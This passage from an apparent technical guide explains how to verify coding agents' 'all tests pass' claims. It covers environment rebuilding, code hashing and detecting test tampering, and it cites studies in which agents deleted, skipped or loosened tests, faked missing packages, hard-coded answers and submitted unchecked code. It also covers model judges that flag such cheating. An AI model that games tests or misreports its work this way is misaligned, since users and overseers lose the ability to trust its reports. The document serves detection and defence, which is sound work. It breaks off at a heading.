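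The lkml report is accurate under every meaning the agent could have intended, but the code is still wrong. Requiring that all tests pass may make this outcome more likely, because an agent can meet the requirement by changing the code to fit a bad test. The agent would have done better work by leaving the colon alone and reporting two known failures, though its summary would have been less impressive. The baseline does give a clue, since two tests unrelated to the request went from failing to passing. An unrequested change like this can be a welcome repair, but it is worth checking.

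The benchmark's design contributed to the trap. The developers had rewritten the two old tests when they removed the colon, but the benchmark used the new versions only for grading. In most projects, the corrected tests would have arrived with the earlier change. Even so, the other nine models on the benchmark's leaderboard handled the same request correctly on their first attempts, and Claude Fable 5 did so in five of its eight attempts.

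### One verdict or one for each meaning

Using one broad default interpretation for every claim is simple. It gives a training program one result per claim, and an agent gains nothing by choosing an easy set of tests. However, it can mark an honest report as false when the agent meant a narrower set of tests. Reporting a verdict for each meaning avoids this, but someone must then choose among four verdicts, and anyone who wants the work accepted will be tempted to choose the most favorable one.

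The checker can work out most of the narrower verdicts from two runs of the project's suite, one on the baseline and one after the change, if it records every test's outcome by name. When the full suite passes, any visible subset will normally get the same verdict, and there is nothing more to report. Tests that depend on run order need a separate run, as do scripts that the agent wrote outside the suite, if they still exist.

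A sensible rule is to base the main verdict on the project's suite, minus any exclusions that the report states and the baseline confirms. If the verdict is "contradicted", the checker should add which narrower readings of the claim still hold. For example, the user can infer from "Contradicted, but the file the agent ran does pass" that the agent probably checked too little, which calls for a different response than a failure in the agent's own run. Results on hidden tests belong in a separate entry because they concern the code rather than the claim.

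### Asking for the command and the summary line

Having the agent fill in the fields is easier than reconstructing them. Holloran requires agents to copy the runner's exact summary line, which gives the counts and usually shows skipped and deselected tests as well. The command should appear next to that line. If the report says "6 passed" after `pytest tests/test_delivery.py`, the reader knows the claim covers only that file and doesn't have to guess how many tests there are.

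The line has to be the last one in the runner's complete output. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, and filtered its output down to lines containing "Checked". The one remaining line gave the number of files checked and showed that Biome had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean". Biome can print that line even when it has found problems, so the line showed only that the check had run. A later check found a formatting error.

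A summary line also does not identify which version of the code was tested. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim include the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it, and what remains unverified. The shop's agent could have written, "On the final commit, `pytest` gave 40 passed. No test covers an order of exactly 50 euros." The user would have known from the second sentence where to look for the bug.

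Nobody has yet measured how far such rules reduce false reports. Holloran describes one developer's experience, and Yang and colleagues present their advice as a proposal that still needs testing. An agent can also copy a line from an old run, and the lkml agent could have supplied a genuine "87 passed". But the requirement adds almost no work, and it gives the checker a specific command and count to test instead of a sentence to interpret.

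## Rebuilding the code and the environment

After deciding which tests a claim covers, the checker needs the code the agent handed over and a suitable environment to run it in. The environment is everything outside the code that can affect a test, including the operating system, the language runtime, the installed packages and the machine's memory. A missing file or wrong package can make an accurate report look false.

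### Capturing the code state

Most projects keep their history in Git, which saves the files as a series of snapshots, or commits. Git labels each commit with a hash, a short string that it computes from the content. Changing one character in any file produces a different hash, so the hash identifies the committed files exactly. The agent's folder usually also contains files that are not in the commit.

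| Files in the agent's folder | Example from the online shop | In the latest commit? |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | The pricing code as last saved | Yes |
| Changed since the commit | The 50-euro rule, if the agent has not committed it | Only the old version |
| Untracked: new files that nobody has added to Git | A new file, `delivery.py` | No |
| Ignored: files that the project tells Git to skip | Installed packages, caches, generated files | No |

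Jarmak therefore treats a commit as a sufficient label only when the folder has no uncommitted changes. Otherwise, the label must cover both the commit and the working files.

The checker should copy whatever the recipient will get. Suppose the shop's agent creates `delivery.py`, forgets to add it to Git and delivers a commit. All 40 tests pass in the agent's folder, but anyone who downloads the commit gets an import error. The agent described its own run truthfully, but its claim is false for the delivered code. If the agent works directly in the user's folder, the untracked file is part of the delivery and the checker must copy it too. Cuadron and Gupta's grader receives only committed work, and they confirmed that a legitimate submission still earned full marks when uncommitted edits were present.

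The tests may need some of the ignored files. Holloran found that a new copy of a project built with Nuxt, a web framework, fails its tests until someone runs `npx nuxt prepare`, which generates configuration files. Copying those files from the agent's folder would get the tests running, but they might come from an older version of the source. Running the project's own command is safer, and it also shows whether the command still works.

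A checker can capture the code in five steps:

1. Stop the agent's processes so that nothing changes the files during the copy.
2. Record the current commit and list the changed, untracked and ignored files.
3. Copy the delivered files to a new folder, adding an ignored file only if the tests need it and no command can generate it.
4. Compute one hash for the whole copy from a sorted list of file paths and the hash of each file's content.
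5. Run the tests on a second copy, hash that copy again afterwards, and store both hashes with the result.

The list in step 4 should also include file permissions. Otherwise a script could lose its execute permission without changing the hash, and a test that calls the script would fail for no visible reason.

### Tying the result to the code

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, show what can go wrong when nothing ties a test run to the delivered code. They gave agents 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to compute how structures bend and stretch. One agent, SimpleAgent, could only run Python code and submit a function. It could submit after running some code, as long as the latest run had returned exit code 0, but nothing compared the submitted function with the code that had run.

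In 15 of 249 finished submissions that had failed an independent evaluation, the agent had changed its function after testing and submitted the new version unchecked. Fourteen of the 15 came from SimpleAgent, about 10% of its 146 failed submissions. The other came from OpenHands, a general-purpose agent that keeps its files between steps and had 103 failed submissions. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna's function for tracking permanent deformation in a metal passed its tests, but the model then changed how the function updates its running total. The submitted version gave a negative total, which is physically impossible.

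These counts leave out late edits that happened to be correct, because the analysis covered only failures. Language models assigned the labels, and the three judges disagreed on at least one label in 145 of the 249 cases. The rule is still clearly flawed, because a script that prints "hello" also returns exit code 0. Rerunning the tests on the submitted function would have fixed this if the checker still had the tests.

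A stored result should therefore identify the code it belongs to, as Gao's fingerprints do. In *Loop Engineering* (2026), a design for running coding agents on production software, each record contains the claim, the thing checked, its version, the verifier, the result and the time. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) also stores the command, its exit code, a hash of the full output and, where possible, the number of tests that ran. Its program takes all of this from the run itself, not from the agent's description.

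Tiwari and colleagues also examine how much code the hash should cover. They hash a module together with everything it depends on, so a result for the shop's pricing tests expires when the pricing code or the currency module it imports changes, but not when someone edits the newsletter. On five public repositories, this required repeating between 7.9% and 81.9% of the checks after a change, while hashing the whole repository required repeating all of them. Hashing only the module itself missed 23% to 68% of the checks that needed repeating. However, their method follows imports between a project's own files, so it could miss a new version of an outside package. For a single claim at the end of a task, hashing the whole repository is simpler and safer.

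### Tests that change what they check

Running tests can alter the work being tested. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of getting agents to check their own work. In one task, Kimi-K2.7-Code had to set up a Git server that published two branches (parallel versions of a project) as web pages. After the agent finished, an automated message asked it to try the system as a user would. It wrote a test that committed extra lines to both branches and pushed them. The pushes worked, but the agent left the test content on the published branches and failed the final grading. In a run without the message, the same model restored the required text before finishing and passed.

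Qwen3.7-Max made a more drastic mistake on the same task. It deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the script that published the pages.

In the same study, a separate reviewing model worked in the agent's live environment and was told never to change the work and to keep its experiments in a temporary folder. A checker that works on a copy does not have to rely on such instructions. If the copy's hash differs after the run, the checker should look at which files changed. New cache files are usually harmless, but a changed source file or database means a second run would start from a different state, so every run needs its own copy.

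### Choosing where to rerun

The checker can run the tests in three places.

| Place | What it exposes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own container | Failures under the agent's own conditions | Hand-installed or invented packages, unrecorded commands, programs left running |
| A fresh container from the same image | Anything the code needs that the agent added only to its container | Faults in the image, such as a wrong runtime version |
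| The project's CI server | Files missing from the commit, differences from the project's official set-up | Tests that the CI file does not run, changes in the server itself |

Rerunning the tests in the agent's own container is the easiest option and the least reliable. Matter (2026, *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*) built four small projects that each required a package the agents had no legitimate way to obtain. The tests could pass only if an agent faked the package or changed the tests. Agents using the set-up tool SetupX did one or the other in all 16 runs without a rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs with a rule in the prompt. SetupX usually still reported success. With a simpler tool that combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem, agents did neither in 16 runs. Matter deliberately made these tasks impossible to complete honestly,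 so the rates do not apply to ordinary work.

A fresh container starts from the same Docker image, the saved set of files used to create containers, as the agent's container did. A fake package that the agent installed outside the repository is missing from the fresh container, so the tests that need it fail. But a fake package inside the repository is copied over with the code, so the checker still has to examine the files the agent added.

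Even in a fresh container, the tests may run the wrong code. Installing a Python project often copies it to a separate folder. If the container image includes a copy made before the agent's changes, the tests may import that copy instead of the changed code. *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark in which agents remove obsolete code, calls for installations that stay linked to the current files. Cuadron and Gupta check that imports come from the project's folder. Another quick check is to break a function deliberately in a spare copy of the project and see whether its tests fail.

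The CI server is closest to what the user's colleagues will see. In one of Holloran's cases, an import worked in every test but failed in the production build, which moves files and so changes the paths between them. "All tests pass" was true, but the code was unusable. CI results also go out of date. One of Holloran's changes passed at 03:13 and failed at 03:20 with no new commit, because one check uses a live database of security warnings and someone had published a warning in between. *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026) notes that over longer periods, servers receive updates and package versions disappear, so old results can no longer be reproduced.

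A fresh container is the best default, because a checker can create identical ones for thousands of claims. A run on the CI server is a useful second check before anyone accepts the work. The agent's own container is mainly useful for explaining why the other results differ from what the agent reported.

### Why the same code gives different results

**Runtime version.** One of Holloran's tests passed under Node 24 but failed under Node 26 on the CI server. The test deleted a cookie by setting its lifetime to zero. A library that imitates a browser set the cookie to expire at the current millisecond, but treated it as expired only after that millisecond had passed. Node 26 was fast enough to read the cookie within that millisecond and still found it, while Node 24 was slower. Holloran now has agents reproduce such failures on the Node version named in the project's settings file.

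The missing `nuxt prepare` command caused failures that had nothing to do with the agents' changes. Several of Holloran's agents separately rediscovered the problem in one session, and each lost time on it. Set-up commands like this belong in the checker's script.

**Packages.** A set-up file that asks for the latest version of a package will install a different version once a new one is released. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which 28 tasks, roughly a third of the total, needed repair. In 43% of those 28, something outside the task had changed since its release, such as a package version, a public service or a web page.

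Test results can differ if the agent had internet access and the checker does not, or the reverse. Too many downloads can also cause failures. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two AI models, running Terminal-Bench at scale easily exceeds the download limits of the sites that host its packages. A checker should therefore install everything beforehand and run the tests offline, unless they need the network.

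**Clock.** Suppose one of the shop's tests uses a voucher that expires on 30 November. The agent's run passes that day, and the checker's run of the same code fails on 1 December. The checker can repeat the run with the clock set to the time of the agent's run, which should be in that run's log.

In the Terminal-Bench audit, 29% of the tasks that needed repair had problems with their limits on processors, memory or time, which contributors had set based on their own usage. The Laguna report describes a test from MicroPython, a small version of Python, that hung forever because the test environment gave its threads too little processor time. A checker should give the tests at least as many resources as the agent had, and should retry a test that times out with a longer limit before counting it as failed.

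### Freezing and replaying the environment

A Docker image's name, such as "python:3.12", can later refer to a newer image. A digest is a hash of the image's content, so it always refers to the same image. Recording the digest is also better than keeping only the Dockerfile, the list of commands that builds the image, because running those commands again may download different packages. Cuadron and Gupta certify the digest for this reason. Their images install packages offline from a fixed collection of about 3,000 files.

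*TimeMachine-bench* (2026), a benchmark about moving old code to newer packages, selects package versions by date instead. Its package index hides everything released after a chosen day, so the installer picks the versions it would have picked on that day. This is useful when an old project never recorded its exact versions.

Even with this care, working environments are hard to build. Cuadron and Gupta accepted an environment only if the developers' own solutions passed every hidden test at all 20 stages of a task. Of 397 environments, 225 passed on the first try. They let GPT-5.6 repair the rest by editing only the Dockerfile, which fixed 167 and left five failing. A later audit found manipulation in 32 of the environments. Some contained code that turned a test's pass on the old code into a failure, so that the test would appear to need the developers' change. The check had missed this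 because it ran inside the environment it was checking. Cuadron and Gupta dropped all 32 and moved the grader to a separate container.

An agent's set-up may also depend on things that nobody recorded. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares an environment, then reruns the finished set of commands in a clean container. The rerun exposes any reliance on temporary settings, cached packages or commands that the agent ran but never saved. In one experiment, a version of the agent repaired problems in the live container without adding the repairs to the saved commands. Its set-up worked in the live container for 66.7% of 54 projects, but in both containers for only 37.0%. When the repairs were saved, the set-up worked in both for 96.3%.

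A checker can do the same when an agent kept no tidy script. Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, extract the set-up commands from the log of an agent's session and replay them in order in a fresh container. They restore the source code separately, as a list of edits, because otherwise a generated file could be added twice, once by the edits and once by the command that produces it. They also record the versions of the packages the agent used. If the replay fails because a package is missing, they install the recorded version and rerun the same test command without changing the program. Environment and execution problems still accounted for 62 of the 350 candidates they excluded from their collection.

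Before running the real suite, the checker can run one trivial test that always passes, as *BreakGuard* (2026) does when it looks for package updates that break a program. If that test fails, the runner is not working. *EnvPilot* (2026), a system for setting up environments, counts an environment as working if the suite runs to the end, even when some assertions fail, but counts failed imports and crashes against it. These errors suggest an environment problem to a checker too, but an agent's change can also break an import. Identical images can also produce different results, which led Cuadron and Gupta to drop four tasks. The checker needs to run flaky tests more than once.

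### Comparing old and new code in two environments

When the agent reported a pass but the delivered code fails in the checker's container, the cause could be the code or the environment. The checker can usually tell which by running the tests in both environments, on the delivered code and on the repository as it was before the agent began. To reproduce the agent's environment, the checker can save the agent's container as a new image and start copies of it. The image contains files but no running programs, so the checker has to restart any database that the tests use.

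| Agent's environment (old / new code) | Checker's environment (old / new code) | What the checker concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass / pass | Pass / pass | Confirmed |
| Pass / fail | Pass / fail | Contradicted: the change breaks a test in both places |
| Pass / pass | Fail / fail | Undetermined: the checker's environment is at fault |
| Pass / pass | Pass / fail | The new code needs something that the checker's environment lacks, so find out what |
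| Pass / fail | Pass / pass | Confirmed, but the agent's own run probably failed |
| Fail / fail | Fail / fail | Compare with the known result for the old code |

The fourth row needs the most care because the old code can pass even if the checker's setup is wrong. The new code may need a package that the agent added to the project's dependency list but the checker failed to install. In that case, the checker should install it and repeat the run. But if the agent installed the package by hand and never listed it, everyone who receives the code will see the same failure, which contradicts the claim.

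In the last row, if the old code was known to fail, the failure predates the change and contradicts the claim unless the report excluded that test. If the old code was known to pass, something has changed in both environments, such as the date or an outside service, and the verdict is undetermined.

*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to build a benchmark of package upgrades, but varies the package version instead of the machine. The old code must first pass with the old package. The new tests must then fail with the upgraded package and unrepaired code, pass once the developers' repair is added, and fail again if the repair is there without the upgrade. All four results must come from the same round of checks, which limits the chance that a change in an outside service explains a difference. Of 4,660 candidates, 203 became tasks in the benchmark.

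Suppose the shop's agent reports 40 passes, but a rerun in a fresh container gives 39 passes and one failure, with the failure in a test of how the checkout displays a total. The checker then runs the other three combinations of code and environment.

| | Agent's container | Fresh container |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | 40 passed | 40 passed |
| New code | 40 passed | 39 passed, 1 failed |

The fresh container works with the old code, so the checker compares the installed packages. The agent's container has version 3 of a package that formats prices, and the fresh one has version 2. The agent's log shows that it upgraded the package while working, and its new code calls a function that exists only in version 3. The project's package list still specifies version 2, so anyone who follows it will see the failure. The checker therefore marks "all 40 tests pass" as contradicted and notes that the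 agent's own run did pass. The agent can fix the problem by changing one line in the package list.

Now suppose the old code also failed that test in the fresh container, although it had passed all 40 tests on the project's CI server the day before. The container may lack the settings for displaying euro amounts. Because the checker's baseline run did not reproduce a known result, the verdict is undetermined until someone repairs the container. This should apply even if the new code passes all 40 tests, because an environment that gives a wrong result for the old code may also give a wrong one for the new code.

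The rule depends on having a known result. *CI-Repair-Bench* periodically reruns its accepted solutions to find those that no longer work. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks from real repositories, runs the relevant tests five times in each environment and discards any environment where the results are unstable, or are wrong before or after the developers' repair. Ordinary projects rarely have such a reference solution, but their CI servers usually record how the last accepted commit performed. If there is no record, the checker can use the result of the old code in the agent's original image, which at least shows what the agent started with.

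## Finding tests that were edited, skipped or weakened

A rerun in a correctly rebuilt environment still uses the agent's test files, so if the agent deleted a failing test, rerunning the suite won't reveal the failure. Test tampering means changing, deleting, skipping or weakening tests, or the settings that control them, so that the suite passes without the behaviour the tests were meant to check. Agents also edit tests for good reasons, so the checker has to find the edits and then determine whether any hid a failure.

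### What an agent can change

| Change | Example from the online shop | What the runner reports |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or renaming a test | The test of the delivery charge disappears | One test fewer, no failure |
| Marking a test as skipped or as an expected failure | The test of the delivery charge carries a "broken for now" mark | A skip or expected failure, usually with exit code 0 |
| Loosening an assertion | The test accepts any charge above zero instead of exactly 5 euros | A pass |
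| Regenerating expected output | The agent overwrites the saved sample invoice with whatever the new code prints | A pass |
| Mocking the code under test | The test swaps the pricing function for a stand-in that always returns 5 | A pass |
| Changing the test configuration | The settings file no longer lists the folder with the pricing tests | Fewer tests, no failure |

Skips and expected failures appear in the runner's summary. Deleted tests lower the total, but only someone who knows the earlier total would notice. Loosened assertions, regenerated outputs and mocks leave the total and the number of passes unchanged.

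Expected outputs are usually saved copies of everything a program printed, called snapshots or golden files. Many tools can rewrite them from the current output. This saves work when the output was meant to change, but if it changed by mistake, the new copy records the wrong output as correct.

A mock is a stand-in that returns preset answers, so a test can run without, for example, a real payment service. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' commits to test files added mocks, compared with 26% of other test-file commits. Mocking is ordinary practice, so these figures do not measure how often a mock replaced the code the test was supposed to check.

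*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team on rewards for training coding agents, sorts these changes into two groups. Test-oracle tampering alters what counts as a right answer, through assertions, saved outputs or skip marks. Evaluation-harness tampering alters how the tests run, through settings, CI files, package versions, time limits or the selection of tests. An automated review of attempts by the model Qwen-Turbo found test-oracle tampering in 3.69% and evaluation-harness tampering in 8.25%. The success rate was 47.3% for attempts with test-oracle tampering and 41.5% for those with evaluation-harness tampering, compared with 60.0% overall.

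The Qwen team's categories are broad, though. In one of its examples of test-oracle tampering, an agent repairing Django acknowledged an instruction about leaving the tests alone, then only created a new test file to reproduce the fault. The percentages therefore cover risky behaviour, some of it harmless.

An agent can also leave the tests unchanged and fit the code to them, for example by returning fixed answers for the exact inputs the tests use. Comparing test files will not reveal this, so a checker needs tests the agent has not seen. Tampering with how results are recorded requires a different safeguard.

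### Most edits to tests are innocent

Agents often edit tests because good programmers do. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 successful repairs by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and found that 81.5% edited a test file. A checker that treated every test edit as suspicious would flag about four out of five of these repairs.

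Deleting tests is not unusual among people either. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 accepted changes to 391 Java projects. Among changes of the same size, those made with an agent's help added tests more often than those made by people alone, but modified tests less often (odds ratios of 0.70 to 0.76) and deleted them less often (0.51 to 0.77). The study covers only accepted changes, and reviewers may already have rejected the worst ones.

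*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures what agents do when they cannot pass tests honestly. It altered tests so that they contradicted the written specification, then told agents to follow the specification, to stop if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking a rule. On tasks built from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% when two assertions contradicted each other. On the tasks with contradictory assertions, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of the cases where they cheated, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods.

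These rates come from 2025 models on tasks designed to be impossible, so they are weak evidence about ordinary work in late 2026. They do suggest that a checker should examine test edits most closely when the test was failing shortly before the agent changed it.

### Comparing the lists and the files

The checker can look for tampering in four steps:

1. Compare the names and outcomes of the tests before and after the change.
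2. Inspect every change to the test files and to the files that control them.
3. Run the original tests on the new code.
4. Run the agent's tests on the old code.

The checker should first compare test names, instead of totals, between the baseline run and the rerun, both of which it needs anyway. An agent that removes two tests and adds two leaves the total unchanged. A renamed test appears as one missing name and one new name, which the checker can pair by comparing the tests' contents. If a test runs once for each value in a list, the checker should record each value as a separate entry, because deleting a value removes a check but leaves the test in place.

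The second step has to cover more than the files with "test" in their names. In a Python project, it also covers the shared set-up code that pytest loads automatically, pytest's settings, saved outputs, the CI file and the package list. A program can flag removed assertions, new skip marks and changed expected values for closer inspection.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tried such a screen on four coding agents that worked through small repositories in three steps each. Each task asked for new tests, so the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps. The screen checked for assertions removed from existing test files, new skip marks, and versions that passed their own tests but failed the original ones. It flagged 45 steps, in which the agents had removed a total of 101 lines of assertions. No agent added a skip mark, and no version passed its own tests while failing the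 original ones.

All 45 alerts came from removed assertions, and Dhuri's results contain no evidence that any of them hid a failure. Someone who counted removed lines would have reported tampering in 9% of steps. But the agents had little reason to tamper, because the tasks were small and most of their work also passed the hidden tests. These results therefore don't show how the same agents behave when they are stuck.

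### Four runs on two versions of the code

Reading the edits shows what changed. Running both versions of the tests on both versions of the code shows whether it mattered.

| | Original tests | Agent's tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Old code** | Which failures predate the change | Whether the agent's tests can tell the old behaviour from the new |
| **New code** | Whether the code still does what the original tests required | The result that the agent reported |

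**Original tests on old code.** This is the baseline run, which shows the failures and skips that the agent did not cause.

Running the **original tests on the new code** is the most informative run, because deleting, skipping or loosening a test has no effect on it. The checker restores the original test files, saved outputs and test settings in a copy of the delivered code. If a settings file also lists the project's packages, the checker should restore only the part about tests, or the code may lose a package it now needs. If a test passed in the baseline but fails here, either the agent broke something or the user asked for different behaviour. SWE-bench's graders also reset the test files, so an agent cannot raise its score by editing them.

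Running the agent's tests on the new code checks the agent's report directly. If the run fails, the claim is doubtful even without evidence of tampering. If it passes, it shows only that the code satisfies the tests the agent left in place.

An agent's test for a new feature should fail on the old code, because the feature did not exist yet. If it passes, it may check behaviour that was already there, which is useful, or it may check nothing. Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote most of their tests after the repair and seldom showed one failing and then passing, so the checker usually has to run the new tests on the old code itself.

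A failure on the old code is weak evidence that a test is good. The test may fail only because it imports a function that the old code lacks, even if its assertion checks nothing. In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) call the rule "fails before, passes after" easy to exploit when agents write the tests, and they also judge whether the assertions are accurate and cover the important cases.

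The four runs are most useful for a single edited test. Suppose the shop asks an agent to lower the delivery charge on small orders from 5 euros to 4. An existing test expects 5 euros for a 20-euro order, so it fails on the new code and the agent has to edit it. If the edited test expects 4, it fails on the old code and passes on the new code. If it accepts any charge above zero, it passes on both, and would still pass if the charge went back to 5 or rose to 40.

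| Original test (old / new code) | Edited test (old / new code) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass / fail | Fail / pass | The test now demands different behaviour, so check that the user asked for it |
| Pass / fail | Pass / pass | The test accepts both behaviours, so the agent probably loosened it |
| Fail / fail | Pass / pass | The edit alone removed the failure: the test was wrong, or the agent weakened it |
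| Fail / pass | Fail / pass | The code repaired the failure and the edit made no difference |
| Pass / pass | Pass / pass | A harmless rewrite, or a weakening that has not hidden anything yet |

The question is still open for the third and fifth rows. For the third, someone has to decide what the right answer is. For the fifth, the checker can plant faults in the code and see whether the edited test still detects them.

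### A suite that shrank from 240 tests to 238

A hypothetical project has 240 tests, of which 236 pass and 4 fail. An agent works on it and reports "all tests pass". The checker reruns the tests on the agent's version. The runner collects 238 tests, of which 235 pass and 3 are skipped, and returns exit code 0. A checker that looked only at the exit code would confirm the claim.

The list of names shows that two tests have disappeared and three others now carry skip marks. The checker restores the original tests and runs them on the new code. This time 235 pass and 5 fail. Sorting the tests by name explains every number:

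| Tests | Before the change | Agent's version | Original tests on new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Fail | Deleted | Fail |
| 1 | Fail | Skipped | Fail |
| 2 | Pass | Skipped | Fail |

The agent fixed one failing test, broke two that used to pass, and hid the new failures by marking those two tests as skipped. It also hid three old failures without fixing them. The number of passing tests fell only from 236 to 235, because the fix offset one of the two losses. That number was 235 with or without the agent's edits to the tests.

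Running the agent's tests on the old code gives 234 passes, 1 failure and 3 skips. The one failure is the test that the agent's work fixed, so at least part of the change is useful.

The verdict on "all tests pass" is "contradicted". The two broken tests also contradict the narrower claim "no new failures". If the agent had written "235 pass; I deleted two old failing tests and skipped three", its report would have been accurate and the user could have asked why it did that, but the code would still break two things.

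The two newly skipped tests passed in the baseline run in the same container, so the skip marks can't be explained by a missing requirement, such as a database. A checker that finds a new skip mark should look up the test in the baseline and read the condition attached to the mark. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent working on the browser qutebrowser that planned a mark to skip tests on versions of a library that lack the feature they need. Such a mark can be legitimate, and a checker can find out by running the tests on a version that has the feature.

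### Planting faults to find weak assertions

Mutation testing measures whether tests detect mistakes in code. A program introduces a small fault, such as replacing "at least" with "more than" or deleting a line, and runs the tests. The fault is caught if any test fails and survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the share of faults that the tests catch.

One obvious fault to plant in the shop's pricing code is to make delivery free only above 50 euros instead of from 50 euros. The 40 tests cover orders of 20 and 80 euros, so they all pass despite the fault. The shop needs a test for an order of exactly 50 euros, because the agent might have made the same mistake.

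If both the original and edited versions of a test pass on the new code, a checker can look for weakened assertions by planting faults in that code and running both versions again. A fault that only the original catches is direct evidence that the edited test is weaker. The difference between the two versions matters more here than how many faults either one catches overall.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 faults in agents' repairs from 271 tasks. The tests that the agents had added caught 68.1% of the faults, more than the existing tests in the same files (45.6%) but fewer than the benchmark's official tests (77.1%). The agents' tests also caught 102 faults that the official tests missed. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), where agents write whole suites from a specification, 88% to 96% of the tests were valid, but the suites caught 38% to 56%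 of the faults. The two studies planted different faults, and writing a suite from a specification is harder than testing one's own repair.

People do not necessarily write stronger tests than coding agents. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports average scores of 75% for Claude, 65% for Cursor, 55% for Codex and 57% for humans. It also classed 8% to 14% of the tests from each source, including humans, as vacuous, so a vacuous test alone is weak evidence of bad intent.

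The main drawback of mutation testing is time, since every planted fault needs another test run. If a suite takes three minutes, 200 faults take ten hours. Running only the tests that reach the changed lines might take five seconds per fault, or about 17 minutes for all 200. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) names mutmut and cosmic-ray as tools that automate the work for Python, but says mutation testing will probably be the slowest part of a thorough suite. Testing several faults at once helps only if each has its own copy of the code, since they would otherwise interfere with each other.

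Some faults also change nothing that a test could detect. Deleting a line that stores a result for later reuse, for example, may only make a program slower. Because of these faults, called equivalent mutants, a good suite can score below 100%. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes an approach from Meta that takes less work. It uses three AI agents to plant a few faults aimed at one specific concern, discard the equivalent ones, and write tests that catch the rest. A checker could similarly plant faults only in code that the edited tests cover. Even then, mutation testing takes too much work to use on every claim and makes more sense when an edited test passes in all four runs and the code matters.

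### Held-out tests, edit detection and model judges

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared three ways to detect reward hacking (passing the check without doing the task). They gave agents 154 programming problems, each in a folder with a solution file, a test script and the test cases, all of which the agent could edit. They held out up to 30% of the test cases. Three commercial agents worked on every problem: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. People then reviewed the flagged submissions.

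Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacking, three used a shortcut that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. In three further cases, a shortcut by Claude also passed the held-out tests because the tests were too similar to each other.

Only Gemini triggered the edit detector. It edited the test script once, removing a time limit, and deleted the script several times after its solution had passed. All of those solutions were correct, so the detector caught no wrong code in this experiment. It also missed every case in which the other two agents hard-coded answers, because they had not touched the test files.

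A model judge is a language model that reads the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution cheats. Of the 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code, 12 cheated. GPT-5 as judge missed two of these and raised three false alarms. Both misses and two of the false alarms came from nine ambiguous problems.

Short puzzles are an easy setting for a judge, because the whole solution fits in one file. Results from other studies are more mixed.

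| Source | Setting | Cheating detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues | Programming puzzles, GPT-5 as judge | 10 of 12 | 3 of 296 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Puzzles with impossible tests | 86% to 89% | Upper bound only |
| Zhong and colleagues | Real repositories with impossible tests | 42% to 65% | Upper bound only |
| *Monitor-Based Interventions* | 1,577 coding attempts, four judges | 67% to 87% | 3.5% to 11.1% |
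| *BenchShield* | Logs of agents' work only | 35% | 62.5% |

The fourth row comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), which tested judges for use in reinforcement learning. The judge in *BenchShield* (2026) did worse than guessing. It received the task, the agent's log and the outcome, but no record from outside the agent's container. The rows show how much a judge depends on the evidence it gets, but they do not rank the models, because the other judges received different material and were tested on different kinds of cheating.

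Zhong and colleagues also give an example of a judge making a mistake on a large repository. A task asked for Django to stop using outdated names for two database settings. The altered test still gave priority to an outdated name, and an agent made the code do the same, explaining that this kept it compatible with older programs. The judge accepted the explanation, although the result contradicted the request.

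Even a good judge raises many false alarms when tampering is rare. If 1% of 10,000 submissions contained tampering, a judge that matched the best one in the fourth row, with 87% of tampering caught and a 4.7% false alarm rate, would flag about 87 tampered submissions and 465 untampered ones. Only about one flag in six would be right. A flag is therefore a good reason to run the original tests or ask a person to check, but it shouldn't trigger an automatic penalty for the agent.

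Making the test files read-only prevents edits but not cheating. *hacktrace* (2026), which builds detectors for cheating in code, includes 41,252 attempts that passed the visible tests without being able to change them. Judges labelled 40% of these as hard-coding answers or adding special cases for the test inputs. The collection was built to study cheating, so this figure doesn't show how common cheating is in ordinary work. Still, checking whether code is correct requires held-out tests as well as restoring the original ones. *SpecBench* (2026) subtracts the pass rate on held-out tests from the pass rate on visible tests, so a program that passes 70% of the held-out tests and 100% of the visible ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. Honest mistakes also contribute to this gap, as the four honest attempts in *EvilGenie* show.

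### When the test was wrong

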